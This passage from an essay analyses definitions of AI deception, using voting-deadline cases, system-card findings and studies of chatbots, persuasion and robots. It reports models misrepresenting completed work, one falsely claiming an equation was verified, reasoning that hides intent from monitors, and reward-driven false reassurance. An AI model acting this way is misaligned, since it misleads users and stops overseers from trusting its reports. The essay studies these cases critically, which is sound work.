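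At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, failed the search test about ten times as often as Astra and gave misleading coding reports about four times as often. OpenAI chose the coding tasks to provoke such behaviour and ran both tests without the standard instructions its products use to prevent it, so these ratios compare the models under test conditions. They also don't show how often either model failed, since a tenfold difference could mean a fall from 50% to 5% or from 1% to 0.1%.

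The search test measures only the model's messages, so a model can fail it even if no user believes what it wrote. D1 and the dictionary definition both require a false belief, so a failed test alone is not enough for deception under either. If a user reads the message and wrongly concludes that the model searched the web, the message has caused a false belief and the dictionary definition is met. D1 is met only if the model also believed that no search had taken place and intended the user to think otherwise. An omission in the message does not show that the model had that belief or that intention.

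Three of the other definitions require further experiments. Applying Ward and colleagues' definition would require knowing whether the model would have admitted the failure if the user had been certain to accept its answer anyway. Chen and colleagues' definition would require testing whether the omission became more common when it earned a higher reward, and Thormann's would require looking for internal states about what the user would believe. Park and colleagues' definition is easier to meet, because the omissions form a pattern and may come from pursuing task completion over accuracy. OpenAI similarly treats deception as a plausible sign that a model puts finishing a task ahead of other safety considerations.

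OpenAI also uses methods that come closer to attributing intent. For the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), it replaced the final answers in past ChatGPT conversations with new ones from Sol and classified the results automatically. It predicted about 30% fewer cases of "misrepresenting work completion" than with the previous model, GPT-5.5. OpenAI says it judges such misbehaviour from the model's chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers. In one case from internal use, Sol edited a research draft to say that an equation had been computed and verified. According to the automated monitor's summary, Sol did this "even though it knew it had not".

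The model's written reasoning may not be a reliable record of what produced its answer, even though the word "knew" makes the case sound like an ordinary lie. Chen and colleagues think it remains uncertain whether such text expresses genuine intention. Park and colleagues describe an experiment in which a model gave an elaborate explanation of why it suspected someone of a crime, although measurements showed that it had chosen suspects by race. If a model's stated reasons can be wrong in this way, a stated plan to mislead is also weaker evidence of intent than it appears.

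A comparison in the GPT-5.6 card shows how this can affect findings. When its tools failed, GPT-5.5 often wrote in its reasoning that it would answer as though it had made the changes. In the cases that a monitor missed, Sol's reasoning often treated the failure as temporary or included a plan to disclose it, but its final answer could still present unverified work as complete. Someone who read only the reasoning might conclude that GPT-5.5 intended to deceive and Sol was confused, even if both gave users equally misleading reports.

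A lack of stated intent is also hard to interpret. OpenAI found that Astra was less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in its reasoning and better able to control what it wrote there. If fewer transcripts reveal an intention to deceive, the cause could therefore be better behaviour or less revealing reasoning. Tests of the final message avoid this problem, but they cannot distinguish a deliberate falsehood from a careless one.

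Anthropic's reporting combines similar standards. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of the Claude Mythos Preview system card, the card's notion of honesty includes truthfulness and non-deception. Truthfulness means asserting only what one believes to be true, so it depends on the model's beliefs. Non-deception means not creating false impressions, for example through framing, and this standard can apply without assuming anything about intent. Anthropic reports on hallucination and sycophancy together in its alignment assessment of Claude Sonnet 5, whereas OpenAI's Astra card puts factual errors in a separate section from deception. If a model invented a voting deadline, Anthropic could therefore count the error in an alignment assessment, while OpenAI could count it in a factuality score.

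Academic studies can be even harder to compare. Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule (2026) report in *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* that 39% of the 18 papers in an earlier review of deceptive algorithms in games gave no formal definition of deception. Readers of those papers have to infer from the experiments whether a misleading move counts as deceptive because of its effect, its benefit to the player or some supposed intention.

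### Cases C and D

The table applies each definition to case C, in which the model made up a date, and case D, in which the model learned to reassure late voters. It assumes that the user believes the false date.

| Definition | Case C | Case D |
|---|---|---|
| D1 | No, if the model had no view about the date | Only if the model disbelieves the date and intends the user to believe it |
| Ward and colleagues | No | Yes, if influencing the voter's response is the reason for the answer and the model does not believe the date |
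| Park and colleagues | No, if false beliefs must be a means to the outcome | Yes, if the false reassurance is systematic |
| Chen and colleagues | No, if any benefit is incidental | Probably, if the falsehood recurs because it brings a benefit and conflicts with what the model believes |
| Thormann | No | No, if the reassurance is only a learned habit |

To help apply Ward and colleagues' test of belief, researchers could put the official notice, with the date of 6 October, into the model's input and ask the question again. If the model in case C now answers 6 October, it had been acting as though 13 October were correct and acts differently once it has the right date. By their definition, it believed the false date, much as the umpire believed his call. Their notion of belief requires surprisingly little, since it can count a date that the model had just made up as something the model believed.

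If the model in case D still tells late voters that the deadline is 13 October after receiving the notice, its answer does not depend on the real deadline, so it does not believe what it tells them. Researchers would then need to find out why it gives this answer. They could train another copy with a reward that did not depend on how late voters responded. If that copy gave the correct date, this would suggest that the original gave the false one to win approval.

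Case D would then be deception under Ward and colleagues' definition. However, their first condition concerns only the voter's response and does not require the model to aim at her false belief as such. A model that had learned to win approval could meet that condition without representing what voters believe.

Thormann's definition would require more. Researchers could tell the model that some late voters have read the official notice and others have not. If it gives both groups the false date, 13 October, it probably has a fixed habit. If it gives that date only to voters who are likely to believe it, and its representation of their beliefs helps cause this choice, case D begins to look like strategic deception.

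## Why intent matters for blame but not for much of the harm

A voter who believes that she can register by post until 13 October, when the deadline is actually 6 October, is likely to miss it whether a campaign lied to her or a database was out of date. Cases like this illustrate Judith Simon's first reason for adopting a broad notion of deception. On the Blog of the APA, she accepts that intent matters for blame, but points out that deception without intent can still have bad consequences ethically, politically and for what people know and believe. Her other two reasons concern how hard it is to discover intent and the responsibility of developers.

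### The argument from harm

The argument has four steps:

1. False beliefs harm people. Being wrong about something important is already a loss, and, as Carson points out, it gets in the way of people's ends. If enough citizens are wrong about a candidate or a deadline, the harm extends to the election.
2. These effects depend on what a person believes, how confident she is and what she does about it. They do not depend on why someone told her the falsehood.
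3. People can acquire false beliefs from a speaker or a machine without anyone intending it.
4. So an inquiry into this harm should not stop where intent stops.

Step 2 needs some qualification, but the conclusion is hard to deny. However, it concerns what to investigate, not what to call it. Someone who studies deaths from poisoning includes the accidental ones without calling them murders. Similarly, a defender of the narrow notion can accept all four steps and say that the inquiry covers misleading as well as deception. To reach the broad notion, Simon needs the further premise that the word "deception" should cover everything that does this kind of harm.

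Simon also describes how deception does harm beyond any single false belief, by making it harder for people to trust those who are trustworthy and distrust those who are not. A voter may go on trusting a chatbot that gives her wrong dates. If she discovers the error, she may also start to distrust the election office, although its dates were right. She can make either mistake even if no one meant to mislead her.

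In *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, Tarsney (2024) also argues from effects. He holds that a system that can persuade voters to support an authoritarian politician is dangerous "regardless of what's going on inside its head". He gives the example of a political campaign that uses a language model to write individual text messages, some of which contain falsehoods that nobody on the staff knows about. The campaign wants to persuade people, but it doesn't intend to give them these particular false beliefs. An investigator looking only for that intention would find nothing, even if the messages changed votes.

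### Degrees of fault

If a voter misses her chance to vote because a chatbot gave her the wrong date, what she can fairly blame its operator for depends on what he knew and wanted.

| Degree of fault | What the operator did |
|---|---|
| Purpose | He gave out 13 October so that voters would miss the deadline. |
| Knowledge | He knew that the date was wrong and left it up to save money. |
| Recklessness | He knew that the date might well be wrong and did not check. |
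| Negligence | He never thought about it, though a careful operator would have checked. |
| Innocent error | He checked the official website that morning, but the website was wrong. |

The voter's loss is the same in every row, while the operator's fault decreases from top to bottom. The narrow notion of deception covers the first row, and the second too if oblique intention counts. But reckless and negligent operators are also at fault, as they would be in many areas of law, so judging by intent alone would excuse them too easily. Simon also wants technology companies to answer for the harm they cause, whether it comes from "ill intent or negligence".

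The order in the table holds only if other things are equal. A reckless operator who puts thousands of votes at risk may deserve more blame than a parent who tells a child that Santa Claus exists, though only the parent intends to create a false belief. Blame also depends on how much is at stake, how easy it would have been to check the claim, and how strongly the speaker encouraged people to rely on him.

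Evans and colleagues (2021), whom Tarsney discusses, apply a standard of negligence to AI systems themselves. They want them to avoid "negligent falsehoods", statements that a contemporary system should have been able to recognise as unacceptably likely to be false. An invented voting deadline could be a negligent falsehood without any intent to deceive. Whether any person had been negligent would be a separate question, since the developers might have taken every precaution they could reasonably have known about.

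### Deception that does no further harm

Suppose a campaign worker falsely tells a man that the registration deadline is 13 October, hoping to stop him from registering. He has already sent in his form, so he loses nothing except his true belief about the date. He would still have a complaint against her if he found out, and it would be more serious than his complaint against a clerk who had told him the same thing by mistake.

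One explanation, which goes back to Kant, is that a deceiver uses another person's reason for her own ends. The man drew a sensible conclusion from a plausible statement, as the campaign worker had counted on him to do. He could not have agreed to her plan, because it could work only if he did not know about it. The clerk had no such plan, and would have been glad for him to know everything she knew about the deadline.

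Another explanation is that the campaign worker broke his trust. When people tell others something, they usually invite them to rely on their word, and she did so in bad faith. This does not explain every case. Mickey deceives the FBI agents listening to his call without breaking their trust, since he never invited it. A breach of trust is also possible without intent to deceive. A company that advertises its chatbot as reliable but never checks it lets down the people who believed the advertisement. The first explanation therefore ties the wrong more closely to intent than the second does.

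If we counted only harms, we would judge the campaign worker and the clerk alike, because neither caused the man to lose his registration. This is a reason to keep track of intent even within a broad notion of deception.

### Whether intent changes the consequences

Step 2 of the argument from harm is plausible for a single false belief at one time. Over a longer period, a person who intends to deceive may behave differently from someone who made an honest error. She can pick the people who are easiest to mislead, or whose mistakes are most useful to her, and she can change her story when a correction appears. Someone who made an honest error usually wants the correction to succeed.

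Tarsney concedes in a footnote that intent can be relevant to consequences. Once someone has adopted a theory of what an intention is, whether a given system has one becomes an empirical question, and the answer could help to predict risks. Perhaps a system that intends to deceive will mislead people in a wider range of circumstances than one that does not. Tarsney adds that a system's mental states might also matter for whether it is blameworthy.

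In an invented example, a chatbot with an outdated database gives 5,000 users a week the wrong registration deadline. 40% believe it, and of those, 5% miss the real one, since most of the others register early anyway. A deceiver sends the same wrong date to only 200 people a week. He chooses people who have not registered and tend to leave things late, so 60% believe him and half of those miss the deadline.

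After a week, the election office notices both errors and publishes a warning. The chatbot's operator corrects the database at once. The deceiver now claims that the office has granted an extension. Of his next 200 targets, 100 believe him, and half of those also miss the deadline.

| | People given a false date | New false beliefs | Missed deadlines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, week 1 | 5,000 | 2,000 | 100 |
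| Deceiver, week 1 | 200 | 120 | 60 |
| Chatbot, week 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Deceiver, week 2 | 200 | 100 | 50 |

In the first week, the honest error does more harm. It produces almost 17 times as many false beliefs as the deceiver, though fewer than twice as many missed deadlines. By the end of the second week, the deceiver has caused more missed deadlines, 110 against 100. The gap would be wider if the operator also wrote to the users who had received the wrong date, which an honest operator, unlike a deceiver, has reason to do. Still, an inquiry limited to intended cases would miss 100 of the 210 lost registrations.

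The deceiver did so much damage with so few messages because he chose his targets and adapted to the correction. Intent makes both more likely but doesn't guarantee either. A spammer who sends everyone the same lie and never updates it does neither. The model in case D, by contrast, already misleads late voters, who have the most to lose. If the developers corrected the date but kept rewarding approval, further training might produce some other false reassurance. How a behaviour responds to correction is therefore a better predictor of harm than whether anyone intends it, though intent is good evidence of how the behaviour will respond.

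Intent may also affect how much trust people lose when they discover they were misled, though the effect can go either way. A man who learns that a campaign lied to him knows that it was willing to mislead him, and he may stop believing anything it tells him. If he learns instead that a database was old, he may distrust only its dates. But a mistake can also give him wider grounds for distrust, because an incompetent campaign could be wrong even about its opening hours, which a dishonest one has no reason to lie about. On the Blog of the APA, Simon writes that people who learn they were talking to a chatbot and not a human being may adjust their trust in the chatbot to a more suitable level, or they may lose trust in the institution that used it and even in public communication generally.

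### Errors in answers about the news

Some of the best evidence of how often chatbots gave misleading answers in 2025 comes from *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters. In late May and early June, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity questions about the news. Journalists then rated the answers on criteria that included accuracy, sourcing and context. Of the 2,709 answers, 45% had at least one significant issue. Sourcing was a significant problem in 31% of answers, accuracy in 20% and context in 14%.

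Many of the factual errors look like case B, where the information was out of date. ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot each named Francis as the current pope in late May, although he had died in April. Copilot did so in an answer that also gave the date of his death. Other errors could have affected people's decisions. Perplexity stated that Czech law prohibits surrogacy, but the law does not regulate it. Someone who believed Perplexity's claim might have given up a plan that the law did not forbid.

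Nothing in these examples suggests that anyone wanted readers to be wrong about who the pope was, but the journalists did not investigate intent. They rated the assistants' output and did not ask any users what they had come to believe. The study therefore shows that misleading output was common, but not how many false beliefs it caused.

The 45% figure also includes answers whose only significant fault was a missing or unsuitable source, although the headline of the EBU's press release, *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025), presents it as how often the assistants misrepresent news. Gemini, for example, had significant sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, but was about as accurate as the other assistants. A true statement with the wrong link may mislead a reader about where it came from, but not about the news. The 20% figure for accuracy is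 a better guide to how often the answers could have caused false beliefs about events. In the same press release, the EBU's media director says that the failings endanger public trust and can deter people from taking part in democracy. This fits Simon's account of harm, but the ratings didn't measure trust or participation.

The way the assistants presented their answers may have made errors harder to notice. They declined to answer only 17 of 3,113 questions. When a Finnish broadcaster asked why NASA astronauts had been stuck in space, Gemini replied that they had not been, and suggested that the user might be thinking of a science fiction film. Two astronauts had in fact spent nine months on a space station when they had planned to stay eight days. An answer like this could make a user less sure of something true, even if it did not fully convince her.

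The percentages are more than a year old, and the quality of such answers can change quickly. In the BBC's own data, the share of answers with significant issues fell from 51% to 37% between its first tests, in December 2024, and this study. The researchers had also told the assistants to use the broadcasters' own material where possible, which most users would not do.

### From wrong answers to false beliefs

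*The Decision to Verify* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants answered questions with the help of a chatbot that was sometimes wrong. Participants who reported more trust or familiarity were less likely to get a question right when the chatbot's first answer was wrong, and more likely to when it was right. This suggests that people who rely on a chatbot adopt its errors along with its correct answers, whatever caused the errors, though some of the wrong answers could have been guesses that participants did not really believe.

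Agreement can mislead people as well. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes an online experiment in which participants tried to discover a rule while talking to an AI agent. The default behaviour of a popular chatbot had a similar effect to giving people only evidence that confirmed their guesses. Participants became more confident without getting closer to the truth.

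For example, suppose the rule is "any three rising numbers" and a user guesses "three rising even numbers". A chatbot that only gives examples that fit her guess offers 2, 4, 6 and then 10, 12, 14. Both examples also fit the real rule, so they cannot show her that she is wrong. If she assumes the chatbot would have given a counterexample if one existed, she becomes more confident in the wrong rule with each example. This can happen without the chatbot stating anything false or anyone wanting her to be mistaken.

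Some users have suffered much more serious harm. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) models long conversations in which users and chatbots reinforced each other's false claims. The data came from 19 people who had relatively severe delusional episodes and gave their transcripts to a study of chatbot harms. Since the researchers chose only severe cases, the results do not show how common such episodes are. The labels describe the chatbots' messages, not any internal state, so the study does not show that a chatbot intended to mislead anyone. The false beliefs also seem to have grown out of what both sides contributed, which makes it harder to identify a single deceiver.

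### Persuasion and accuracy

In research on persuasion, somebody does have an aim, but it need not be to spread falsehoods. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom. Participants discussed a political issue with one of 19 language models, which the researchers had instructed to persuade them of a particular position. Participants rated their agreement with political statements before and after the conversation. The researchers also checked the accuracy of 466,769 claims the models made.

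The most effective instruction encouraged the models to provide facts and evidence. It shifted opinions by 10.6 percentage points on average, compared with 8.3 points when the instruction was only "Be as persuasive as you can". When told to provide facts and evidence, one version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims in an average conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under the other instructions. But the methods that made the models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. Neither instruction asked for falsehoods, so the additional inaccuracy appears to have been a by-product of persuasion, as in Tarsney's campaign example.

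The accuracy figures for the models' output and the participants' opinion ratings do not together measure false belief. A participant who supported a policy more after reading an invented statistic may well have believed the statistic, but the rating records only her support for the policy. She might also have changed her mind because of another claim that was true.

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, measured belief more directly. American participants named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, rated their belief in it from 0 to 100, and then discussed it with a language model that the researchers had told to argue for or against it. In the first experiment, which had 1,092 participants and used a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards, arguing for the theory raised belief by 13.6 points on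 average, and arguing against it lowered belief by 12.1. An automated fact-check rated 91% of the theories false, so arguing for them mostly moved people towards error.

Immediately after the experiment's first conversation, trust in AI had risen more among participants whose model had argued for the theory than among those whose model had argued against it. In a second conversation, the first group learned that the AI had misled them and saw its false claims rebutted. Their belief in the theory fell by 19.2 points, to below where it had started. So a correction can undo even deliberate deception, but this one reached everybody straight away, and the deceiver did not reply with a new story.

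A later experiment comes closer to testing whether aims matter. The researchers told the ordinary version of GPT-4o to persuade people using only accurate and truthful arguments. When it argued for a conspiracy theory under this instruction, belief rose by 4.6 points, compared with 11.9 in a similar experiment without the instruction. The share of its checkable claims that were clearly false fell from 22.8% to 5.9%.

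This shows that requiring honesty can prevent much of the harm, but it does not isolate the effect of intent. The researchers wanted the model to promote the theory in both versions and changed only the means it could use. A test of intent itself would compare a false statement made on purpose with the same statement made by mistake. By step 2 of the argument from harm, listeners who could not tell the two apart should be equally misled. The rise of 4.6 points also shows that a model can strengthen people's belief in mostly false theories while making few clearly false claims.

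### Whom people hold responsible

People who have received misleading answers from a chatbot often hold its makers responsible without supposing that it meant to mislead them. In *Banal Deception and Human-AI Ecosystems*, Zhan, Xu and colleagues (2025) surveyed 220 ChatGPT users in the United Kingdom and the United States who had all previously reported encountering deceptive responses. The paper uses Natale's term "banal deception" for false or misleading output that the AI produces without any goal or plan. When asked who was responsible for ChatGPT's potentially misleading answers, 50.45% of respondents chose its designers or creators, 21.36% chose ChatGPT itself and 10% chose the users.

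The researchers also interviewed 12 of the participants. Nine stressed that ChatGPT does not deceive people intentionally, and one of these said "I take it as incompetence." Interviewees could hold more than one party responsible; eight named the developers and five named the company that runs the service. They expected developers to design systems that check data and choose sources carefully, which sounds more like a standard of care than an accusation of lying. However, "responsible" can mean that someone is to blame for a problem or just that it is their job to fix it, and we can't tell from the survey answers which one participants meant.

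After receiving deceptive answers, 54.1% of those surveyed continued to use ChatGPT, 38.6% used it less and 7.3% stopped. This is consistent with people forgiving incompetence more readily than betrayal, but the survey had no comparison group of people who thought ChatGPT had lied to them. Those who continued may simply have found it useful.

Intent is more prominent in *Human perceptions of social robot deception behaviors* (Rosero, Dula and colleagues, 2024), in which 498 participants each read one of three short stories about robots. In the first, a robot tells Maria, who has Alzheimer's disease, that her husband will be home soon, although it knows he is dead. In the second, a cleaning robot in a holiday home secretly films a guest. In the third, a robot that cannot feel anything complains to a fellow shop worker that it will be sore from carrying a couch.

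| Story | Deceptiveness (0 to 100) | Approval (−100 to 100) |
|---|---|---|
| False comfort for Maria | 62.4 | 22.7 |
| Secret filming | 78.3 | −74.6 |
| Pretended soreness | 60.4 | −39.3 |

Participants thought that the robots in the first and third stories were about equally deceptive, but on average they approved only of the first. Many of those who justified it mentioned sparing Maria's feelings or preventing harm. So judging that something is deceptive does not settle whether anyone is to blame for it.

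Rosero and colleagues conjecture that participants may have disapproved so strongly of the filming because they saw it as a betrayal. But secretly filming a guest also invades her privacy, even if it gives her no false beliefs. Because each kind of deception appeared in only one story, the ratings cannot separate objections to the betrayal from objections to the invasion of privacy.

Participants also said whether they thought anyone else in the story had been deceptive. In the filming story, 111 of 161 named the owner or manager of the property, and only 16 named the robot's programmer or creator. In the story about soreness, about three quarters named nobody else. These numbers do not support the claim in Brewer Gillham's (2024) press summary, *Will humans accept robots that can lie?*, that people usually blame third parties like developers for unacceptable deceptions. The question was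 about who deceived, not whom to blame, and even in the filming story few participants named developers. They may have named the owner because he was the one with an obvious reason to film guests without telling them.

Acting through a machine may also protect people from blame they deserve. Rosero and colleagues describe research by Gratch and Fast in which students received harsh feedback while studying for an exam. The students assigned less blame to an AI agent they thought somebody had programmed in advance than to an avatar they thought represented a person responding in real time. If voters react the same way, they may blame an operator less for instructing a chatbot to give them the wrong deadline than for telling them himself, although he intends the same false belief in both cases.

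## The case for a broad notion in the ethics of AI

Before Simon wrote about chatbots, ethicists were arguing about unintended deception by social robots, which interact with people as companions, carers or toys. Some wanted to keep the intent requirement, and others wanted to look at what users came to believe.

### Robots that seem to care

Paro is a furry robot seal that carers use to comfort older people. British researchers had agreed on five ethical principles for robotics, including one that robots should not exploit vulnerable users through deceptive design. Sorell and Draper (2017), in *Second thoughts about privacy, safety and deception*, point out difficulties in interpreting three of these principles. They take deception to require "the intentional creation of false beliefs". In their view, using Paro is not deceptive, because it can comfort people without anyone intending them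 to think it is a real seal.

Amanda and Noel Sharkey, who write on the ethics of robotics, replied in 2021 that a robot's appearance and behaviour can deceive people even if nobody intended it. Paro's makers wanted it to remind people of a pet, but some users wrongly come to believe that it has feelings. In the Sharkeys' view, someone who believes that a robot cares about her is deceived.

The two sides disagree about intent and also about which false belief matters. Sorell and Draper ask whether anyone takes Paro for an animal, while the Sharkeys ask whether anyone thinks it has feelings. A defender of the narrow notion could agree with the Sharkeys that the belief about feelings matters. If a designer who believes that a robot feels nothing gives it a sad face so that patients will think it is sad, he deceives them under D1. So even if robots deceive people about having feelings, it does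 not follow that deception can be unintended.

The Sharkeys also argue from animal camouflage and from dolls. Some care homes give baby dolls to people with dementia, and many of them come to believe that the doll is a real baby. They try to feed it, and some give up their own bed for it. The manufacturers made the dolls as children's toys.

These examples support different definitions. Camouflage fits the functional account, but toy dolls do not, because the reason they look like babies is not that people with dementia mistake them for babies. If the doll deceives anyone, it does so only in the dictionary's sense, like the white object that looks red. If the carer hands the patient the doll knowing what she will believe, it is more natural to say that he deceives her. He then at least obliquely intends her false belief, so the example no longer shows that deception can occur without any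 intent.

The Sharkeys do not condemn all such illusions. They think deception is wrong when it does harm, for example when relatives visit an old man less often because they think his robot keeps him company. Designers and sellers who should have foreseen a harmful deception are then partly responsible for it. For sensitive uses, such as the care of small children, the Sharkeys would make manufacturers prove that a robot does no psychological harm, much as drug companies must show that a medicine is safe.

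### Starting from the person deceived

In *Social robot deception and the culture of trust*, Sætra (2021) also starts from the effect on the recipient, which he says makes intent less important. He focuses on what the recipient expected and experienced. A seller in a market where everyone haggles does not betray a buyer by naming too high a price, because the buyer knows the custom. A voter who asks a chatbot for a deadline has no similar reason to expect a wrong answer.

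Sætra takes this approach because he is interested in how robots might change trust throughout a society, and people's trust depends on what happens to them. He suggests that if robots repeatedly exploit people's social instincts, people may become less willing to trust both machines and one another. He presents this as a mechanism that researchers still need to study.

His approach can count more things as deception than the dictionary does. He calls it full deception when someone takes a robot for a person or an animal, and partial deception when someone knows that it is a machine but cannot help reacting to it as if it were alive. He compares partial deception to the way people behave better near a poster of a pair of eyes. But people can react to the poster without believing that it is watching them, and a woman who feels sorry for a robot while knowing that it feels nothing may have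 no false belief either. Unless her reaction counts as a kind of belief, it would be clearer to say that the robot influences her without deceiving her.

Danaher, in *Robot Betrayal*, argues that some apparent cases are not really deception. He divides robotic deception by what the false signal is about:

- External state deception concerns the outside world, such as a false weather forecast.
- Superficial state deception suggests that the robot has a capacity or inner state that it lacks.
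- Hidden state deception conceals a capacity that the robot has. For example, it turns its eyes away from someone while a hidden camera goes on recording her.

Danaher considers hidden state deception the most worrying kind and describes it as a form of betrayal. He thinks superficial state deception is usually not deception at all. He argues from ethical behaviourism, the view that outward behaviour is the best evidence anyone has of another's inner states, at least for ethical purposes. A woman cannot look into her partner's mind to check that he loves her, so she has to go by what he does. Likewise, if a robot behaves affectionately, and does so richly and consistently enough, its user is justified in treating the affection as real, though a pair of painted eyes would not be enough to show that a robot can see.

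Sætra objects that superficial and hidden states are hard to separate, because a robot that fakes empathy also hides its lack of empathy. But a lack of empathy is not a capacity, so it is not quite what Danaher means by a hidden state. Sætra gives a better example, in which a robot holds its chin and seems to ponder a question. This suggests that the robot needs to think, and so conceals its capacity to answer at once.

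Danaher's argument also has a gap, because a justified belief can still be false. He presents ethical behaviourism as a claim about evidence and leaves open what mental states are. If a robot behaves affectionately in every way its user can observe but feels nothing, she has good reason to believe, falsely, that it feels affection. She may deserve no criticism for believing this, but she may still have been misled.

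Danaher's own definition of robotic deception lies between the narrow and the broad notion. The robot must use a signal in a way that violates the usual expectations, and this must serve an ulterior end, its own or somebody else's. He thinks philosophers have concentrated too much on conscious intention, but he still requires a purpose. A wrong voting deadline would be external state deception if it met this definition. The outdated database in case B serves no ulterior end, so it would not qualify. The false reassurance in case D might qualify if it helps the company keep its users.

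### Simon's four types

Simon (2025), in *Generative AI, Quadruple Deception & Trust*, applies the broad notion to generative AI and distinguishes four types of deception:

1. Users may be wrong about what they are dealing with, for example by taking a chatbot for a human customer agent.
2. They may be wrong about what AI is capable of, for example by believing that a chatbot understands or cares about them.
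3. They may believe misleading content that someone has produced with AI, such as a deepfake or a scientific paper with invented references.
4. They may mistake the function of a tool that includes generative AI, for example by assuming that it finds existing text when it composes new text.

A single conversation about the voting deadline could involve all four. A voter might think that she is writing to a county clerk, that the clerk understands her situation, that the deadline is 13 October, and that the clerk copied this date from the official calendar. Each mistake makes the others more dangerous. If she knew that a program had written the answer, for example, she might check the date.

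Intent plays a different part in each case. Someone who makes a deepfake of a politician often intends people to believe it, while a company that adds AI to its search engine may only want a better product. Simon points out that some people who call AI conscious may believe it and others may not. The narrow notion of deception, which requires intent, would therefore exclude many instances of what she describes.

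Even the broad notion requires a false belief, and Simon and Danaher disagree about whether users who attribute empathy or consciousness to a chatbot have one. Simon regards it as obvious that current AI systems only simulate these, which would make these users mistaken. Danaher would first ask how complete and consistent the chatbot's behaviour was. A false belief about a deadline raises no such difficulty, since anyone can look up the right one.

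### When intent is hard to discover

Simon's first reason for the broad notion concerns harm. Her second is that outsiders often cannot tell whether anyone intended the deception. A voter, for example, sees only the chatbot's answer. If voters had to discover the intentions behind it before complaining of deception, they could hardly ever complain.

This explains why a word that does not depend on intent is useful, but it does not show that the word should be "deception". If a woman's umbrella disappears from a café, she may never learn whether someone stole it or took it by mistake, but her uncertainty does not turn an honest mistake into theft. She can report the umbrella missing without deciding which happened. Similarly, the voter can say that the chatbot misled her.

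A stronger version of the argument concerns incentives. If a company can be accused of deception only when it knows what its chatbot tells people, it has a reason not to find out. Under D1, a manager who reads the complaints and leaves the false date online may be a deceiver, but one who never reads them is not. A broad notion removes this advantage, but a rule that companies must check their chatbots' answers would also remove it, without redefining deception.

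Even on the broad notion, an investigator has to show that the user formed a false belief and that the answer caused it, which can be hard. But researchers can ask users what they believe, or test how people respond to the same answer, without access to the company. This should usually be easier than working out who in the company, if anyone, intended to deceive.

### The analogy with discrimination law

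Simon's third reason is that dropping the intent requirement makes it easier to hold AI developers responsible for harm. On the Blog of the APA, she draws an analogy with discrimination. Philosophers and lawyers disagree about whether discrimination requires an intention to discriminate (disparate treatment) or whether an unequal effect can be enough (disparate impact). Intent is hard to prove, so workers find it easier to sue an employer over effects. Simon thinks people harmed by AI should have a similar advantage.

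Suppose an employer gives every applicant the same written test. In one ethnic group 100 of 200 applicants pass, and in another 30 of 100 do. This is disparate treatment if the employer chose the test to exclude the second group, but not if he thought it would identify good workers. Even then, the applicants who failed may be able to bring a claim of disparate impact, because the difference between 50% and 30% is unlikely to be due to chance.

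Even then, the employer can defend the test by showing that it is related to the job and serves a valid business purpose, as National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) explains. An unequal effect therefore begins a disparate-impact case but does not automatically make the employer liable.

Disparate impact has lost much of its official US support since Simon's article appeared, although it remains part of the law. An executive order of April 2025 had already directed federal agencies to stop enforcing it. In December 2025, the Justice Department removed it from its rules for organisations that receive federal money. Only the federal government could enforce those rules, because a 2001 Supreme Court decision had barred private individuals from suing under them, according to National Law Review's *DOJ Eliminates Disparate-Impact Liability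 Under Title VI* (2026). The Transportation and Labor Departments made similar changes in June and July 2026, as Mondaq's *Disparate Impact Theory Faces Further Federal Scrutiny* reports. The Education Department followed later in July, according to ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026).

Employment law is different, because workers can still bring disparate-impact claims under Title VII, the federal employment law, and under many state laws. In June 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the guidelines of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency for discrimination at work, were unconstitutional. But National Law Review's *The Death of Disparate Impact?* (2026) notes that this opinion is neither a court ruling nor a change in legislation, and binds only the EEOC. The Supreme Court may still change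 workers' right to bring these claims. Law360's *Justices Poised To Scrutinize Bias Test Disfavored By Trump* reports that the Court will review the role of disparate-impact evidence in a school admissions dispute, with possible consequences for employment.

None of this refutes Simon, since a government can abandon a morally sound doctrine, but it does show that the analogy rests on a disputed case. The opinion, as quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Office of Legal Counsel Concludes That Disparate Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), treats disparate impact as an "evidentiary mechanism to smoke out intentional discrimination". On this reading, unequal effects matter because they can be evidence of a hidden intention.

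Someone could say the same about deception. If a chatbot's errors regularly favoured the company that ran it, an investigator could infer that someone at the company wanted them. Allowing this inference would make intent easier to prove while keeping it in the definition. It would not help against a company that had no such intention, and Simon wants to hold those companies responsible too. So a reader who thinks discrimination requires intent will probably think the same about deception, and the analogy gives him little reason to change his mind.

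If the reader accepts disparate impact in its traditional form, though, the analogy gives some support to the broad use of "deception". Lawyers apply "discrimination" to both disparate treatment and disparate impact, but give each its own name and rules. In its new enforcement plan, for example, the EEOC calls disparate treatment "inherently" more egregious. Similarly, someone who adopts the broad notion can speak of intended and unintended deception and judge them differently.

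But a defender of the narrow notion can draw the same distinction by contrasting deceiving with merely misleading. The analogy supports having a category that includes unintended effects and holding someone responsible for them, but it doesn't support any particular name for that category.

The name matters more when a rule already contains it. A law that prohibits only discrimination allows any practice that does not count as discrimination. Similarly, the British principle about robots warns against deceptive design. On Sorell and Draper's definition, a manufacturer who never meant to create a false belief complies with that part of the principle, however many users he misleads. Anyone who wants the principle to protect those users must either read "deceptive" broadly or rewrite the principle. This is probably the best argument for Simon's choice of word, though it applies only to rules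 that use the word.

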